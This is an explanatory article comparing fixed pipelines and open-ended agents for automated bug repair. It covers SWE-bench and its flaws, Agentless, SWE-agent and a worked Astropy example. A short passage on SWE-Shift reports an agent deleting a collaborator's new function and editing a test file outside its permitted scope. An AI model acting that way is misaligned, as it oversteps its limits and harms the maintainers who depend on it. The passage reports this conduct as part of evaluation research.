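# Fixed pipelines and open-ended agents for AI software engineering: autonomy, predictability and the code changes each produces

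## Fixed pipelines, open-ended agents and the terms used to compare them

Automated issue resolution is the use of software to fix problems that people have reported in other software. Each report, called an issue, is usually a short text, such as a bug description or a request for a change that a user posts on GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code. An issue is resolved with a patch, a set of changes that removes some lines of code and adds others. A developer submits the patch as a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. Since 2024, researchers and companies have built many systems in which a large language model writes the patch without human intervention.

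A language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a test on its own. A surrounding program, called the scaffold, sends the model instructions, offers it tools, runs the commands the model outputs, returns the results, and trims the conversation when it grows too long for the model to process at once. Many engineers now call this program a harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, traces the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026, along with the formula that an agent is a model plus a harness.

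A model's only information about a project is what the scaffold passes to it and what it remembers from training, so the same model can succeed in one scaffold and fail in another. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, ran 169 repair tasks through two configurations of one harness. The first supplied the whole conversation in time order. The second mechanically shortened old tool results as space ran out, and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. Complete solutions rose from 43 with the first to 72 with the second. Lewis deliberately limited the context window to 20,480 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), so the size of the gain may not carry over to a model with plenty of room.

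A scaffold that helps one model may not help another. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that changing the harness affects pass rates for some pairings of model and harness, but whether the rates rise or fall depends on the model. Scaffolds also change faster than models do. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that an update can alter the available tools, or how the work ends, while the model stays the same.

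### Who decides the next step

One question sorts the designs: when a step ends, does the program or the model choose what happens next?

In a **fixed pipeline**, the program determines what happens next by following steps that people wrote and ordered in advance. The model supplies the content of each step. It may identify the suspicious files, then the suspicious lines, then write a correction, but it cannot decide to go back and look at another file. Agentless, a system from 2024, is the usual example. A fixed pipeline can contain loops, such as sending a failed patch back for revision up to ten times, but people set both the condition and the limit.

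In an **open-ended agent**, the model chooses each action, such as a search or a test run. The scaffold carries out the action and returns the output, which the model reads before choosing the next action. This continues until the model submits its work or hits a limit. SWE-agent, also from 2024, works like this.

In a **staged agent**, people set the stages and the model picks its own actions within each one. *TDFlow* (2025) describes such a system. As in Agentless, its model cannot decide which stage comes next, but its stages consist of sub-agents with tools. The difference between these categories is a matter of degree, and a pipeline that lets the model make a few searches during one step is already somewhat closer to a staged agent.

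The literature has no settled names for fixed pipelines and open-ended agents. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* makes the same distinction between "workflows", in which predefined code paths direct the model and its tools, and "agents", in which the model directs its own process, but it calls both "agentic systems". *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" for any model-based system that writes patches for issues, including Agentless. A reader can therefore infer very little about control from the word "agent" alone. *PatchPilot* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms "human-based planning" and "agent-based planning", which at least identify the criterion. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) also divides systems by control flow, into agentic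 pipelines and agents.

Staged agents are the hardest to classify. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) defines pipeline-based tools as having fixed stages and no agentic behaviour. It also describes AgentScope, which reproduces, fixes and tests in that order and gives each stage to an agent with its own tools. AgentScope is not a pipeline by that definition, but it fits Ceka and colleagues' "workflow-based" category, which requires only predefined task flows with explicit boundaries between modules.

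AutoCodeRover, an early system that gives the model a set of code-search commands, has also been classified both ways. *PhoenixRepair* (2026) lists it beside Agentless as a "procedure-based" method (the same idea as "procedural", as opposed to "agentic"). *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) lists it beside SWE-agent as a single-agent framework, and Li and colleagues also classify it as an agent. So a published average for "workflows" or "agents" means little unless the reader checks which systems it includes.

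| Work | Name where people set the steps | Name where the model chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | workflow | agent |
| Ceka and colleagues | workflow-based (staged agents fit too) | open-process |
| Li and colleagues | human-based planning | agent-based planning |
| *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* | pipeline-based | agent-based |
| *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* | agentic pipeline | agent |
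| *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* | workflow-based | single-agent or multi-agent |

### SWE-bench and what it measures

Much of the evidence about these designs comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of 2,294 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a real issue that a developer fixed in a pull request that also changed the project's tests. The system being evaluated receives the issue text and the code from before the fix. It is not given the developer's patch or the tests that will be used to grade its own patch.

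Grading uses two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests pass on the old code and should still pass after the patch, so they check whether it has broken something else. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both sets passes, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one old test gets no credit. The resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved.

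Running all 2,294 tasks is expensive, so most researchers use a subset. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks and SWE-bench Verified has 500. OpenAI selected the Verified tasks in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidates, with three engineers on each, and discarded those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. A lead of two percentage points means six more tasks solved on Lite, or ten more on Verified.

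Even a perfect score on Verified would cover a narrow slice of a programmer's work. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe it as a test of small, clearly written bug fixes in famous projects:

- The web framework Django supplies nearly half the tasks, and the five largest projects over 80%.
- The reviewers judged that an experienced engineer who knew the code would need under fifteen minutes for 39% of the tasks, and between fifteen minutes and an hour for another 52%. Only three tasks looked like more than four hours' work.
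- The developers' own fixes in the quickest group changed five lines on average.
- About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, and half the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

The tasks rarely involve designing a feature or working out what a vague request means, and the tests don't measure whether a patch is readable or longer than it needs to be.

The benchmark's reputation has since fallen considerably. Brand and Denain estimated in June 2025 that 5% to 10% of the Verified tasks were faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set, even if every task outside the audit is sound. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail the issue never mentions,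 such as the name of a new function.

OpenAI also found that every leading model it probed could reproduce the developer's fix or the task's exact wording for at least some tasks. It stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Epoch AI still runs Verified but now labels it "Flawed" (*SWE-bench Verified*). *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that nobody should publish such scores without a record of what auditors checked and removed.

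These faults affect some comparisons more than others. When two scaffolds run the same model on the same tasks, a test that rejects nearly all correct patches lowers both scores by about the same amount, so the difference between them can remain. Memorised fixes are a more difficult problem, because a model that has memorised which file to change does not need a good search procedure, and search is one of the main ways pipelines and agents differ. Contamination could therefore make two designs look more alike than they would on unfamiliar code.

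### Predictable steps and predictable results

Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks because they offer "predictability and consistency". A system can have one of these properties without the other.

Process predictability means that an operator knows before a run which steps will happen and the most they can cost. A fixed pipeline is predictable in this sense because its steps are set in advance. If it makes four model calls to find the faulty code and then ten to generate candidate patches, it makes fourteen calls on every task, and only the length of the text varies. Nobody can list an open-ended agent's steps beforehand. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) ran seven recent models in one harness and found that the median number of steps per run ranged from 33 to 166 across models, with little relation to the score.

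A scaffold can still impose a maximum cost on any design. Epoch AI's agent loop allows 2 million tokens of fresh text and 20 million tokens of re-read text per task, and a model that passes either limit must submit its work as it stands. An operator can therefore cap the bill for an open-ended agent, but cannot know what the agent will do within that cap or whether it will run out partway through a repair.

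Predictability of the outcome means that a system that succeeds at a task will succeed again if given the same task. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so two runs can produce different patches. Li and colleagues argue that this randomness builds up when the model makes all the critical decisions, and that a fixed workflow is therefore steadier. This is plausible but incomplete, because a fixed order removes the randomness in choosing steps but not the randomness within them. A fixed order can also make an early mistake permanent. Li and colleagues fault Agentless because it has to start over, and cannot refine its diagnosis, when its patches fail their checks. An agent that detects the mistake can return to an earlier step. Repeated runs are needed to determine which effect is larger.

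A resolve rate from a single run doesn't measure how consistently a system solves the same tasks. Suppose two systems each resolve 50% of tasks, so a leaderboard shows them as tied. The first solves the same half in every run, while the second has an even chance of solving each task in each run. After five runs, the first will have solved half the tasks all five times, and the second only about 3% of them (0.5⁵). That is a large difference for someone who has to rely on the tool.

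Models still rarely succeed on every attempt at a hard task. Pigott's benchmark has 100 tasks that practising engineers wrote for large codebases, and each model attempted each task five times. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs. Pigott chose the tasks for their difficulty, though, and the 80 include any that the models failed every time, so the figure reflects inability as well as unreliability. All the models also used the same harness, so the result doesn't show whether a pipeline would have been more consistent.

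### A bug in Astropy

A small bug from SWE-bench Verified, astropy-7166, makes the difference between the designs easier to see. Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, contains a metaclass named `InheritDocstrings`. A metaclass is code that Python runs whenever it creates a class of a certain kind. According to Astropy's *InheritDocstrings* documentation, this one fills in missing descriptions, called docstrings in Python. If a class redefines a method from its parent class without giving it a docstring, the method gets the parent's.

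The code does this by looping over the members of the new class. For each public function that lacks a docstring, it searches the parent classes for a member with the same name and copies the docstring across. The bug comes from using `inspect.isfunction` to check whether a member is a function. A property in Python is a method that programmers read as if it were a plain value, writing `star.mass` instead of `star.mass()`. Python wraps such a method in a property object, and `inspect.isfunction` returns False for that object, so the loop skips it.

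```python
class Star(metaclass=InheritDocstrings):
    @property
    def mass(self):
        "Mass in kilograms."

class Dwarf(Star):
    @property
    def mass(self):          # should inherit the description
        return 1.0e30        # but Dwarf.mass.__doc__ stays empty
```

Nothing crashes. The documentation is simply missing. Astropy's *Full Changelog* lists the repair under version 3.1, from December 2018.

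Changing one line is enough to repair the metaclass in `astropy/utils/misc.py`, and there is more than one way to write that line. In *SWE-Shift* (2026), which tests how coding agents cope when someone else edits the code while they work, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol widened the line's condition to accept a function or a property. A copy of the metaclass in another Python library, utilipy, accepts a function or any "data descriptor", a broader category that includes properties. Both versions would pass a test that checks only properties, although their text differs and utilipy's version also accepts other data descriptors.

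This bug is relatively easy to find because the issue names both the metaclass and the faulty call. In the run that Ceka and colleagues show, AutoCodeRover begins by searching for those two names. The fix has also been public since 2018, so a current model may well have seen it in training.

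## How a fixed pipeline repairs a bug

Agentless repairs a bug in three phases: it finds the code to change, generates candidate patches, and tests them to pick one. Xia, Deng and colleagues built the system at the University of Illinois to find out whether automated repair needed agents, and they describe it in *AGENTLESS* (2024). They released it in July 2024 and later that year added tests that reproduce the bug and a second way of finding files. OpenAutoCoder's *Agentless experiments on SWE-Bench*, the instructions published with the code, lists the commands for the revised version.

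### Finding the code to change

A large project contains more code than a model can usefully read at once, so Agentless narrows the search from files to functions to lines.

To find the files, a script prints the project's folders as an indented tree, with names but no contents. The model reads the tree and the issue and returns a ranked list of suspicious files. File names can be uninformative, so Agentless also searches the contents using embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that similar texts get similar lists. Before this search, the model rules out folders that look irrelevant. A script then compares the issue with chunks of the remaining code and ranks the files by similarity. On SWE-bench Lite, the model's list included the right files for 78.67% of issues, and the embedding search found them for 70.33%. The top three files from the two lists combined included them for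 81.67%.

To find the classes and functions, the model reads a skeleton of each file, which keeps the headers and some comments but omits the code inside each function. Skeletons work better than whole files. The model's selection included the right code for 58.33% of issues with skeletons and 53.67% with full text, and skeletons cost $0.02 per issue instead of $0.15. Xia and colleagues think the longer text confused the model.

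To find the lines, the model reads the full code of the classes and functions it picked and names the places to edit. Agentless repeats this step four times with some randomness, producing four lists of locations. Each list covered the developer's edit for 48% to 50% of issues, and the four together covered it for 56.33%.

In an invented run on astropy-7166, the missing-docstring bug, the tree lists `astropy/utils/misc.py`, but a model that doesn't remember the file from training might leave it out because the name `misc.py` doesn't suggest docstrings. The embedding search is more likely to find it, since the issue and the file both contain the name `InheritDocstrings`. Once the file is on the list, the remaining steps are easy. The skeleton shows the class, the model selects it, and at least some of the four lists include the line that calls `inspect.isfunction`.

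### Writing forty candidates

For each list of locations, a script copies the code at those locations, plus ten lines on either side, and sends it to the model with the issue. The model writes ten candidate patches per list, forty in all. It writes one of the ten by always choosing the most likely next token, and the other nine by choosing tokens partly at random.

Each candidate is a search/replace edit, which consists of an exact copy of the old lines followed by the new ones. A simplified edit for the Astropy bug would be:

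```
<<<<<<< SEARCH
if (inspect.isfunction(val) and
=======
if ((inspect.isfunction(val) or isinstance(val, property)) and
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

The model copies the old line and writes a new one, and a script finds the old line in the file and replaces it. The model doesn't have to rewrite the whole file, which saves money and makes accidental changes less likely. However, the edit fails if the model miscopies the old line.

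Keeping the four lists separate means that a bad one spoils only ten of the forty candidates. Agentless resolved 96 of the 300 issues with separate lists, compared with 88 when Xia and colleagues generated all forty candidates from a single list and 85 when they merged the four lists into one long prompt. One candidate per list was already enough to resolve 80 issues, and generating more than forty in total brought no further gain.

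### Choosing one patch

Agentless has to choose a patch without seeing the benchmark's hidden tests, so it assembles its own.

It starts with regression tests. A script runs the project's existing tests on the unmodified code and keeps those that pass. Some of these may check the behaviour that has to change, so the model reads the list and removes any that a correct fix might break. SWE-bench already has a suitable list of tests, but its maintainers asked developers not to use it. With that list, Agentless would have resolved 98 issues instead of 96.

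The model then writes forty possible reproducers. Each should print "Issue reproduced" if the bug appears, "Issue resolved" if it doesn't, and "Other issues" if something unexpected happens. A script runs them on the unmodified code, discards any that fail to reproduce the issue, and keeps the most common version of the rest. For the Astropy bug, a reproducer could define the `Star` and `Dwarf` classes and check whether `Dwarf.mass.__doc__` is empty.

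These reproducers are often wrong. Agentless produced one for 213 of the 300 issues, but only 94 printed "Issue resolved" when Xia and colleagues applied the developer's own fix. The other 119 would reject a correct patch. Agentless limits the harm by giving the regression tests priority and by ignoring the reproducer if no candidate patch passes it.

Finally, a script chooses among the surviving candidates by vote. It rewrites each one in a standard form, without comments or differences in spacing, and selects the version that appears most often.

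Here is how the selection might go for astropy-7166, with invented counts:

| What replaces `inspect.isfunction(val)` | Candidates | Regression tests failed | Reproducer prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| `callable(val)` | 14 | 0 | Issue reproduced |
| accept functions and properties | 11 | 0 | Issue resolved |
| accept functions and data descriptors | 7 | 0 | Issue resolved |
| accept properties only | 5 | 1 | Issue resolved |
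| nothing, because the edit does not apply | 3 | – | – |

A vote among the 37 usable candidates would choose `callable(val)`, which changes nothing for properties because property objects aren't callable. The regression tests remove the five candidates that accept only properties, since those stop ordinary methods from inheriting docstrings. `callable(val)` still leads among the remaining 32. The reproducer then removes the 14 copies of `callable(val)`, and the version that accepts functions and properties wins by 11 votes to 7.

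If the reproducer had been faulty and rejected every candidate, Agentless would have ignored it and submitted `callable(val)`. The vote only measures how often the model wrote each patch, so a common mistake beats a rarer correct answer. It also counts the two correct versions separately, because it compares their text rather than their behaviour.

The real results show the same dependence on reproducers. Voting alone resolved 77 issues, adding regression tests raised the total to 81, and adding reproducers raised it to 96. At least one of the forty candidates was correct for 126 issues, so Agentless submitted a wrong patch for 30 issues even though it had generated a correct one.

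### Separate scripts and a predictable bill

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), a study of the source code of thirteen coding systems, describes Agentless as ten stages of independent scripts connected by JSONL files (text files with one record per line). Every model call is single-turn, meaning the model receives one prompt and returns its answer, and nothing from the exchange carries over to later calls automatically.

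The localization scripts, for example, write a file called `loc_outputs.jsonl`. Each record holds the files, functions and lines that the model chose for one issue, along with its raw answers and the number of tokens used. The repair script reads its locations from such a file. An operator can therefore stop after any stage, see what the model chose, correct a record by hand, or rerun the repair without repeating localization. But information only moves forward, so a failed test can lower a candidate's ranking but cannot trigger a new search for the faulty code.

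OpenAutoCoder's commands set the number of outputs for each step, and Xia and colleagues report what each step cost on average:

| Step | Model outputs per issue | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Find files, including the folders to ignore | 2 | $0.06 |
| Find classes and functions | 1 | $0.02 |
| Find edit locations | 4 | $0.07 |
| Write patches | 40 | $0.29 |
| Choose regression tests | 1 | $0.01 |
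| Write reproducers | 40 | $0.25 |
| Total | 88 | $0.70 |

The total is 88 outputs whether the issue is trivial or impossible. The maximum cost follows from the same settings. If step *i* produces *nᵢ* outputs, with a prompt of at most *aᵢ* tokens and an answer of at most *bᵢ* tokens, then

maximum cost = Σ *nᵢ* (*aᵢ* × input price + *bᵢ* × output price)

An operator knows every term in the maximum cost before the run, since the model's context window limits the prompt's length even if nothing else does. The actual cost is usually much lower because most prompts and answers are short.

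The $0.70 covers only the model. Agentless also runs the project's tests once on the original code, runs the forty reproducers on that same code, and then runs both the regression tests and the chosen reproducer on each of the forty patches. Each issue can therefore require up to 121 test runs, which can take a long time if the project's test suite is slow.

### Why errors multiply

Because no stage can repair an earlier mistake, an issue is resolved only if every stage succeeds. The chance of success is therefore a product:

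P(resolved) = P(right files) × P(right lines, given the files) × P(a correct candidate, given the lines) × P(choosing it, given that it exists)

Suppose the four stages succeed 80%, 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. Although each stage usually succeeds, the whole pipeline succeeds on only about 31% of issues (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.31). Raising all four rates to 90% would bring the total to about 66%.

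The measurements for Agentless are close to these numbers. It kept the right files for 81.67% of issues and the right locations for 56.33%, wrote a correct candidate for 42%, and submitted one for 32%. Dividing each figure by the one before gives the success rate of each step, and multiplying these rates gives the overall rate, 0.82 × 0.69 × 0.75 × 0.76 ≈ 0.32. The step rates are approximate because the location figures use the developer's fix as the standard, and a correct patch can change different lines.

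The weakest step is going from the right files to the right lines. If it were perfect and the other steps stayed the same, Agentless would resolve about 46% of issues. Perfect selection would give 42%, and perfect file-finding about 39%. The gains from better localization would probably be smaller in practice, because issues that fail at one stage tend to be hard and might fail at a later stage anyway.

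Generating more candidates helps less than it would if the candidates were independent. If each of forty independent candidates had a 5% chance of being correct, at least one would be correct 87% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). But ten candidates share each prompt, and if the faulty line isn't in that prompt, all ten will probably be wrong.

### The 2024 results and the argument about agents

The July 2024 version resolved 82 SWE-bench Lite issues (27.33%) at $0.34 each, and the revised version resolved 96 (32.00%) at $0.70 each. Nearly all of the improvement seems to come from the reproducers, because the revised version resolved only 81 issues without them.

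This was the best result of any open-source system at the time, though eight closed-source systems scored higher. SWE-agent, running the same GPT-4o model, resolved 18.33% of issues at $2.53 per issue, while Moatless, another agent using GPT-4o, resolved 24.67% at $0.14 per issue.

A better model raised the scores considerably. In December 2024, OpenAutoCoder's *Agentless* (2024) reported 50.8% on Verified and 40.7% on Lite for version 1.5 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 38.8% and 32.00% with GPT-4o. By then, Agentless no longer led open-source agents. *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1*, by Neubig and Wang, reports 53% and 41.7% for an open-ended agent that also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent solved eleven more tasks on Verified and three more on Lite, differences too small to show from single runs which system is better.

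Other developers soon built on the design. RepoGraph added a map of how parts of the code relate and resolved 89 Lite issues, seven more than the July version it started from. Agentless Lite finds files through embedding-based retrieval. Researchers have also used Agentless Mini, a reduced version of Agentless, to train models.

Xia and colleagues give three reasons for avoiding agents. First, an agent has to use tools correctly, and a badly designed tool or a malformed command wastes calls. Second, it makes decisions over many turns, sometimes 30 or 40, so it can stray from the task and leave a record that is hard to debug. Third, models are poor at detecting false information, so one bad reproducer can cause errors in every later step.

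The last argument has some support from Agentless's own reproduction tests, more than half of which did not pass when run on the correct fix. An agent that relied on such a test could spend its whole run trying to satisfy it, whereas Agentless follows a fixed rule and continues. But all three arguments concern what models could do in 2024, and Xia and colleagues attribute these weaknesses to the gap between humans and "current" models.

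The main objection, from Li and colleagues, is that Agentless cannot refine its diagnosis after a failed check. Suppose Agentless does not rank `misc.py` among the top three files for the Astropy bug. All forty candidate patches then edit the wrong code, and the reproducer prints "Issue reproduced" for each of them. A programmer would take forty failures in a row as strong evidence of looking in the wrong place. Agentless instead ignores the reproducer and submits one of the patches. Li and colleagues' own system, PatchPilot, uses failed checks to refine a patch.

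The 2024 results partly support this reply. Agentless performed about as well as the leading closed-source agents when the issue contained a clue to the bug's location, but worse when it contained none, which Xia and colleagues attribute to the agents' search tools. About half the issues in Lite name the file that needs editing, which favours a system with only one chance to find it. A pipeline like this will probably do worse than its Lite score at a company whose users describe symptoms and never mention file names.

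### Single-call repair with 2026 models

Two studies from 2026 test only one part of this design, a single call that writes the patch, using much newer models. Neither generates forty candidates or runs tests before submitting, so a full pipeline would score differently.

*What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (Sam-Bodden, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 70 of the 71 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose official fix changes more than one file. The remaining task was excluded because its official fix failed its own tests. The model received code from the correct files and had one attempt to write a patch, with up to two retries if the edit did not apply. It resolved 27% of the tasks when given the whole files, 36% when given only the parts that needed editing, and 33% when given those parts with outlines of the remaining code.

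The differences between these three figures may be due to chance. When Sam-Bodden repeated the 36% condition with identical settings, the outcome changed on 6 of the 70 tasks. It matters more that all three figures are low. Localization was perfect by design, and in two of the conditions the prompt also identified the functions to edit, but the model failed on nearly two thirds or more of the tasks in every condition. Multi-file tasks are harder than most of Verified, so the failure rate would be lower on the full benchmark.

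*Skip the Compressor* (Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) used a more varied and recent sample: 300 issues from 300 Python projects, created between January 2025 and May 2026. Its method of finding files resembles the first step of Agentless. The model receives a list of file paths and names the files that must change. It does this twice, independently, and the program keeps the files named in both answers. The model can then request up to four text searches, which add short extracts from other files, before it writes one patch.

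| What the model saw | GPT-5.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Files it chose, plus extracts | 43.7% | 46.7% |
| The files that the developer changed | 49.3% | 46.3% |
| No code, only the issue | 8.7% | 13.0% |

GPT-5.6 scored 5.7 percentage points lower when it chose its own files than when it was given the right ones, while Claude Opus 5 showed no measurable drop. Even with the right files, both models failed on about half the issues. Writing a correct patch in one attempt is therefore now the main obstacle for these models, rather than finding the file. The file-level result is less informative about how well they find the right lines, which was the weakest step for Agentless.

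Letting the model name the files also worked better than choosing whole files by their word overlap with the issue. The word-overlap method resolved about 34% of issues with either model. This is consistent with the Agentless measurements, where having the model read the file tree worked better than the embedding search.

Some repairs failed because the patch could not be applied to the code, a separate problem from misunderstanding the bug. This happened with about one in six of Claude Opus 5's patches, and Yang and colleagues did not let the model try again. The models they tested wrote patches as diffs, a standard format that marks added and removed lines. Sam-Bodden found in early tests that seven of nine diffs written by a model did not apply, and used search/replace edits instead. A pipeline can check whether a patch applies and request another if it doesn't, without giving the model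 any control over the order of steps.

The GPT-5.6 version cost $0.151 per issue, so it could add candidates and tests and still cost less than Agentless did in 2024. The alternative is an agent that can reopen files as it works, which Yang and colleagues did not test. They suggest it could recover some of the losses caused by incomplete or altered context, though each extra read would take another turn and more tokens.

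## How an open-ended agent repairs a bug

An open-ended agent repeats a cycle that Yao and colleagues formalised in 2023 as ReAct, short for "reasoning" and "acting". In each turn, the model writes a thought, which explains the next step, and an action. The program then returns the action's result, called an observation. Seven of the thirteen systems whose source code Rombaut studied use such a loop as their main control structure.

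The mechanism fits in a few lines of simplified Python:

```python
history = [instructions, issue]
while within_limits(history):
    reply = model(history)               # thought and action
    history.append(reply)
    if reply.is_final:
        break
    history.append(run(reply.action))    # observation
```

The model keeps nothing between calls, so the program sends the whole history each time. That history includes the model's earlier thoughts, which act as notes for later calls. In some current products, people can no longer read these thoughts in full. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows that OpenAI's coding agent Codex receives the model's reasoning as encrypted text with a short summary, and sends the encrypted text back with the next request. Someone checking a Codex run afterwards can see every command and its output, but only a summary of the reasoning.

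### SWE-agent's commands

The models of early 2024 used an ordinary Linux shell badly. They moved through folders one at a time, ran searches that returned pages of irrelevant lines, and didn't notice when their edits went wrong. To address this, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues designed commands for a language model in *SWE-agent*, as other engineers design screens and menus for people, and called the result an agent-computer interface.

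The model searches with `find_file`, `search_file` and `search_dir`. If a search finds more than 50 matches, the program shows none of them and suggests a narrower query. The `open` command shows at most 100 lines of a file, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below, and the model can scroll or jump to a line. The `edit` command replaces a range of lines and then displays the new version. The model can also run ordinary shell commands, which it uses to run Python scripts and tests.

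SWE-agent checks every edit to a Python file with a linter, a program that detects errors without running the code. If the edit introduces a syntax error, bad indentation or an undefined name, SWE-agent undoes it and sends the model a message containing the error, the rejected code and the original code. When Yang and colleagues left the rejected code out of this message, the model repeated the same faulty command more often. One drawback of the check is that it also rejects edits that would break the code only temporarily. To delete a function's argument, for example, the model must either remove every use of it first or make all the changes in one edit.

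SWE-agent also trims the history. It shortens every command output except the last five to a single line. If the model's reply doesn't follow the required format, SWE-agent prompts the model again until it gets a valid reply, then deletes all but the first error message.

The run ends when the model issues `submit`, which collects all its edits into a patch and closes the shell. In the experiments, Yang and colleagues also limited spending to $4 per task, and the program submitted whatever edits existed when a run reached that limit.

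With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent resolved 12.47% of the full SWE-bench and 54 of the 300 Lite tasks (18.0%). To find out which parts of the interface mattered, Yang and colleagues changed one at a time and ran Lite again:

| Change to the interface | Resolve rate | Fewer tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No `edit` command, only shell editing | 10.3% | 23 |
| `edit` without the linter | 15.0% | 9 |
| Search results shown one by one | 12.0% | 18 |
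| No search commands | 15.7% | 7 |
| 30 lines of a file at a time | 14.3% | 11 |
| The whole file at once | 12.7% | 16 |
| Full history, with nothing shortened | 15.0% | 9 |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% | 5 |

The one-by-one search is the most instructive of these, because it did worse than having no search commands. When a search returned many matches, the model went through every one, sometimes using up its budget or context window. A tool that suits a person can therefore make an agent perform worse. The smallest differences are less convincing, since Yang and colleagues found that the set of solved tasks changed considerably between runs, even though the average stayed fairly steady.

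In the SWE-agent paper, an agent with only a shell resolved 11.0% of SWE-bench Lite with a worked example and 7.3% without one. The paper's headline gain of 10.7 percentage points is measured against the lower figure, but SWE-agent had a worked example, so the 7-point gain over the higher figure is the fairer comparison.

Even with the linter's help, editing was hard for GPT-4 Turbo. In 51.7% of runs on the full benchmark, the linter rejected at least one edit. Any attempt at editing had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but that chance fell to 57.2% after one failure. Xia and colleagues had this kind of weakness in mind when they argued against agents in 2024.

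### The Astropy bug in the loop

The following run on astropy-7166, the missing-docstring bug, is invented, but it uses SWE-agent's real commands:

| Turn | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_dir "InheritDocstrings"` | Several files, including `astropy/utils/misc.py` |
| 2 | `open` that file at the metaclass | The loop that calls `inspect.isfunction` |
| 3 | `create reproduce.py` | An empty file |
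| 4 | `edit`, adding the `Star` and `Dwarf` classes and a line that prints `Dwarf.mass.__doc__` | The finished script |
| 5 | `python reproduce.py` | `None`, so the bug appears |
| 6 | `open` the metaclass again | The same loop |
| 7 | `edit`, changing the check to `callable(val)` | The linter accepts the edit |
| 8 | `python reproduce.py` | Still `None` |
| 9 | `edit`, accepting functions and properties | The linter accepts the edit |
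| 10 | `python reproduce.py` | `Mass in kilograms.` |
| 11 | `pytest` on the existing tests for `misc.py` | All pass |
| 12 | `rm reproduce.py` | No output |
| 13 | `submit` | The patch |

At turn 8, the result `None` shows that the model's first idea, `callable(val)`, was wrong. In the invented Agentless run, this was the most common candidate and would have won the vote without the reproducer. The agent has no other candidates to choose from, so it uses the result to work out that a property object isn't callable, then corrects the line. If it had started in the wrong file, it could have recovered in the same way, by searching again.

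SWE-agent does not require most of these turns, though. The issue names the faulty call, so a model might edit the line at turn 3 and submit at turn 4 without running anything. If that edit was `callable(val)`, the linter would accept it, because it checks syntax and undefined names rather than behaviour. Even so, Yang and colleagues observed that GPT-4 Turbo always began its successful runs by either creating a reproduction file or searching for the code, and that from the fifth turn onwards it mostly alternated between editing and running Python.

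The model could also skip turn 12, and `reproduce.py` would then become part of the patch because `submit` gathers all the edits. The hidden tests would probably still pass, and the benchmark would count the task as resolved, but a maintainer would have to ask for the file to be removed.

*SWE-Shift*, the benchmark of mid-task code changes, includes part of a real run on this bug. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had read the faulty loop but not yet edited it when the experimenters, acting as a maintainer, moved the check into a new helper protected by a lock. The model inspected the repository's state and who had made the changes at step 8, reread the metaclass at step 9, and widened the condition inside the new helper at step 11, leaving the lock intact. The patch passed every check. A search/replace edit that Agentless had prepared from the old file would have failed to apply because the line it needed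 to find had changed.

Agents often cope less well than this. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 46% of *SWE-Shift*'s trials when nothing changed, but in only 13% when the experimenters intervened. In a Django task, it removed a function that a collaborator had just added, and all 39 of the original tests still passed. In a scikit-learn task, its fix worked, but it also edited a test file outside the permitted scope. The freedom to edit anything that lets an agent adapt also lets it make changes nobody requested.

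### OpenHands and mini-swe-agent

OpenHands and mini-swe-agent are both open-source, open-ended agents. *Harness Engineering*, which compares their code as of July 2026, describes OpenHands's loop as the most elaborate of the eleven it covers and mini-swe-agent's as the simplest.

OpenHands offers the model more than 25 tools. It records every event in its own file and uses this log to build the history it gives the model. The log can branch, so an operator can replay a run or return to an earlier point and continue differently. The model may request several actions at once, and OpenHands can run them in parallel if they don't need the same file, terminal or browser. A separate component checks for five signs that the model is stuck, such as repeating an action that keeps failing or alternating between the same two steps.

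mini-swe-agent, from the SWE-agent team, has one tool, the shell. Its agent class is about 100 lines of Python and works much like the loop at the start of this section. It has no special commands for search or editing, no event log and no parallel actions, and it never shortens the history. It does have limits on the number of calls, the cost and the running time, and it stops after too many badly formatted replies in a row.

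The small system, mini-swe-agent, scores surprisingly well. The SWE-agent team found that it resolved 65% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic reported 70% for the same model in an unpublished scaffold. With Gemini 3 Pro, mini-swe-agent reached 74%. *Harness Engineering* lists a self-reported 77.6% for OpenHands, but the configuration was different, so the gap doesn't show how much OpenHands' extra code helps.

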